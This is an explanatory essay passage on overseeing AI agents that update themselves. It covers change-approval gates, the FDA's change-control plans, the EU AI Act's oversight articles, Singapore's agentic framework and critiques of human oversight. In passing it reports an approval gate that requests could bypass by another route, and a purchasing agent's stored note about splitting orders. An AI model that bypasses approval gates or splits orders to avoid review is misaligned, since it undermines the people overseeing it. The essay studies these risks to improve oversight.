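Freezing is the simplest option to verify, but the firm has to freeze the weights, memory, tools, instructions and connections together. If the buyer runs on a model that another company hosts, that company may still update the model. Even a fully frozen team can become unsuitable as suppliers, prices and the other side's agents change. A frozen buyer would also never learn that one supplier cuts its prices on the last day of the month.

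Freezing after a problem requires a way to restore an earlier state, and deletion isn't always enough. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a report from the team behind a health assistant called Kicker, describes a test in which researchers deleted a travel plan from an agent's memory and confirmed that it was gone. After the agent had been idle for 11 minutes, an entry reappeared because the software had extracted the information again from the original conversation, which was still on file. The system had a separate, more thorough procedure for forgetting, which this test didn't use. If the manager deletes the buyer's note about splitting orders, she also has to remove whatever the buyer could relearn it from.

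The same report describes a system that tests each change before adopting it. It runs the current and proposed instructions on the same cases, tries to repair any failures, and keeps the current version if nothing passes. The researchers proposed two deliberately risky changes on three models, and the system rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt them. With one model, adopting the changes untested would have raised violations from 21 in 140 runs to 39 for one change and 55 for the other.

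A gate that rejected everything would have scored 21 out of 21, so the rejections alone don't show that this gate can tell good changes from bad ones. The system did accept a repaired version of one change, which then produced no violations in 84 attacks, compared with 9 before the repair. A general rule the researchers wrote by hand did equally well. Zero violations in 84 attacks is also limited evidence of safety, because a version with a true violation rate of 3.5% would pass that many independent attacks about one time in twenty. The developers state that the gate provides no statistical guarantee of safety.

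Chance affects ordinary performance tests as well. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested an agent on tasks it had solved at every attempt. After accepted updates, the agent failed at least once on 9.5% of those tasks. When the researchers reran an unchanged version, the figure was 25.9%. A single comparison before and after an update can therefore show a loss that the update didn't cause, or hide one that it did. The firm has to repeat each test, which raises the cost again.

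Small risks add up over many updates, as they do over the steps of a long task. If each change that passes the tests has an independent 2% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 50 such changes is harmful is about 64%. *SEABench* (2026), a test designed for such sequences, lets an agent learn over a series of tasks, then switches learning off and compares the agent's safety with that of one that never learned. The result describes the agent only as it was when learning stopped.

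People can approve a change in stages. In *Agentic inverse design of spatially programmed materials* (2026), a research agent must get a person's consent for a limited trial of any improvement it proposes. After the trial, the agent restores the old method and reports the results, and the person decides whether to adopt the change. This keeps a trial from becoming permanent just because nobody remembered to end it. The paper doesn't measure whether the procedure improves decisions.

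An approval gate for changes needs the same protection as one for actions. In the first open-source release of *EvoAgent* (2026), only the user interface required confirmation of a new skill, so a request made by another route could bypass it. The later version lets the agent propose changes but not make them, and rejects an update if the skill has changed since the proposal. It keeps one previous version of the skill, so a user can undo only the latest change.

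The firm can approve a range of changes instead of deciding on every update. It might let the buyer change which of ten suppliers it prefers, but forbid it to add a supplier or a tool. If ordinary software enforces those limits, they hold for every version of the buyer, as a spending cap does. But the firm also has to accept every choice within the limits, even if the buyer sends all its orders to the worst of the ten suppliers for a month.

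### Advance approval in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves ranges of change for medical AI. Normally, the maker of a medical device must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the maker to include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make the planned changes without another application.

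The agency set out what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, whose final version for AI-enabled software appeared in December 2024. The example in the last column is invented.

| Part of the plan | What the developer specifies | For software that detects bleeding on head scans |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change | Retrain the model on images from two new types of scanner |
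| Modification protocol | How the developer will collect data, retrain, test and release the update | Release it only if it detects at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms than before |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | It may get worse on old scanners, so test those separately |

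The developer must not release an update that fails its test. A change that the plan doesn't describe, or that the developer makes without following the protocol, falls under the ordinary rules and may need a new application. The plan can't cover a change to the device's intended use, such as making the software detect tumours too. The developer generally needs a new review to change the plan itself, since otherwise it could widen its own permission.

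The guarantee is procedural, because the FDA examines the limits and the tests beforehand but doesn't check each new version before release. Patients therefore depend on the developer to run the tests honestly and on the tests to measure the right things. That is reasonable for a single function with a known answer, such as detecting bleeding on a scan, because doctors can establish whether the bleeding was there.

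A purchasing team would be harder to cover. The developer could specify that an updated buying agent must reject at least 95% of planted bad orders, but nobody has a complete set of correct purchasing decisions to test it against. Five agents could each stay within their own plan and still form an untested team, so the plan would have to require a test of the whole team. It would also have to cover what the agents write in their memories, perhaps by allowing notes about prices and delivery times but not about how to get orders approved.

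### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, includes duties on human oversight and rules about change. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or act as safety components in certain products. Buying screws would normally fall outside this category, but suppose the firm also uses a team of agents to screen job applicants. The Act's "provider" is roughly the developer.

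Gaube and colleagues describe Article 14 as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. The article requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider builds in the necessary measures, identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

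| What Article 14 requires overseers to be able to do | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The recruiter misses a fault |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows about the bias and accepts a wrong ranking anyway |
| Interpret the output correctly | She has 30 seconds per applicant and doesn't try |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system | She never does |
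| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | She halts it after the rejections have gone out |

Article 14 therefore requires abilities and measures, and a provider can comply even if the overseers catch few mistakes. It requires that people *can* oversee the system "effectively", but it sets no catch rate or maximum level of harm. Other articles come closer to regulating outcomes. Article 9 requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 14 also has one rule that resembles an approval gate, though it doesn't guarantee that the approved result is correct. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and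 border control.

Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops. The hiring agents would create one if they learned from the performance of people they had recommended, because the firm would never find out how well the rejected applicants would have done. The same paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors from interacting with people or other systems, which is relevant to any team of agents. The Act doesn't define "continue to learn", so it is debatable whether the rule on feedback loops covers an agent that only stores notes.

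Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The recruiter's employer must therefore give her the authority to use the stop button as well as access to it.

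Article 43(4) requires the provider to assess a system again after a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that continues to learn are exempt from reassessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A deployer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties under Article 25, so a firm that extensively rebuilds its hiring agents could become legally responsible for the whole system.

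The exemption resembles the FDA's plan but differs in who approves the range of allowed changes. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, providers assess their own systems. They therefore set the limits for later changes without prior approval from an outside body, though authorities can investigate afterwards.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the *National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

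### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Unlike the EU Act, the framework is voluntary and deals specifically with agents. It asks organisations to assess and limit the risks before deployment, including by restricting an agent's tools, data and autonomy. It also asks them to make people meaningfully accountable by defining significant checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's action. Finally, it asks them to use technical controls throughout an agent's life and enable users to act responsibly.

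For the purchasing firm, this framework is more useful than the EU Act because it covers agents that buy screws as well as those that screen applicants. It also includes a warning that people may trust an agent too much after it has performed reliably. But the framework is voluntary, so a firm that ignores it breaks no law. The EU Act lets authorities investigate and impose fines, but it covers a narrower set of systems and these powers apply later. Under both, the firm is left to find out whether its overseers notice mistakes.

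### The person nearest to the accident

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how an overseer with only limited control can take the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking while its own software was driving, and the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment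 in 2023. She was partly at fault, but Uber had given her a monotonous task that people are known to do badly and had removed a safeguard against her inattention.

The purchasing manager could end up in a similar position. Suppose the developer's update makes the buyer worse at recognising fraudulent suppliers, and she approves a €12,000 payment from a one-line summary. Her name is on the approval, but nobody at the firm has read the release note that records the developer's decision. Gaube and colleagues warn about oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm they are unable to prevent.

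Ben Green (2022) takes the criticism further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and argues that people generally can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed or controversial systems, because officials can answer objections by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. On this account, a weak overseer may do more harm than none if a government would otherwise have rejected the system.

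Green wants to shift the burden from individual overseers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case before the agency could adopt the algorithm. The evidence on catch rates suggests that many current arrangements would fail this standard. The argument is weaker where the agency would use the algorithm anyway, because removing the overseer would then remove a check without preventing the algorithm's use.

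Defenders of oversight rules can reply that naming an overseer ensures that someone must answer for mistakes, even if she prevents few of them. Without a named overseer, the firm can refer a wronged supplier to the developer, who can refer it to the company that hosts the model. An overseer has to explain what happened, but she can do so without accepting blame, a distinction that Baum and colleagues draw. Gaube and colleagues likewise insist that oversight doesn't arise by itself and that organisations must assign it explicitly.

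Holding a named person accountable works only if that person had a real choice and can obtain an explanation. The manager can answer for approving the payment, but not for an update she didn't know about. A better arrangement would name a person for each kind of change. Someone at the developer would answer for new weights, and the head of IT for new tools and permissions. Whoever decided that the buying agent could keep its own notes without review should answer for those notes.
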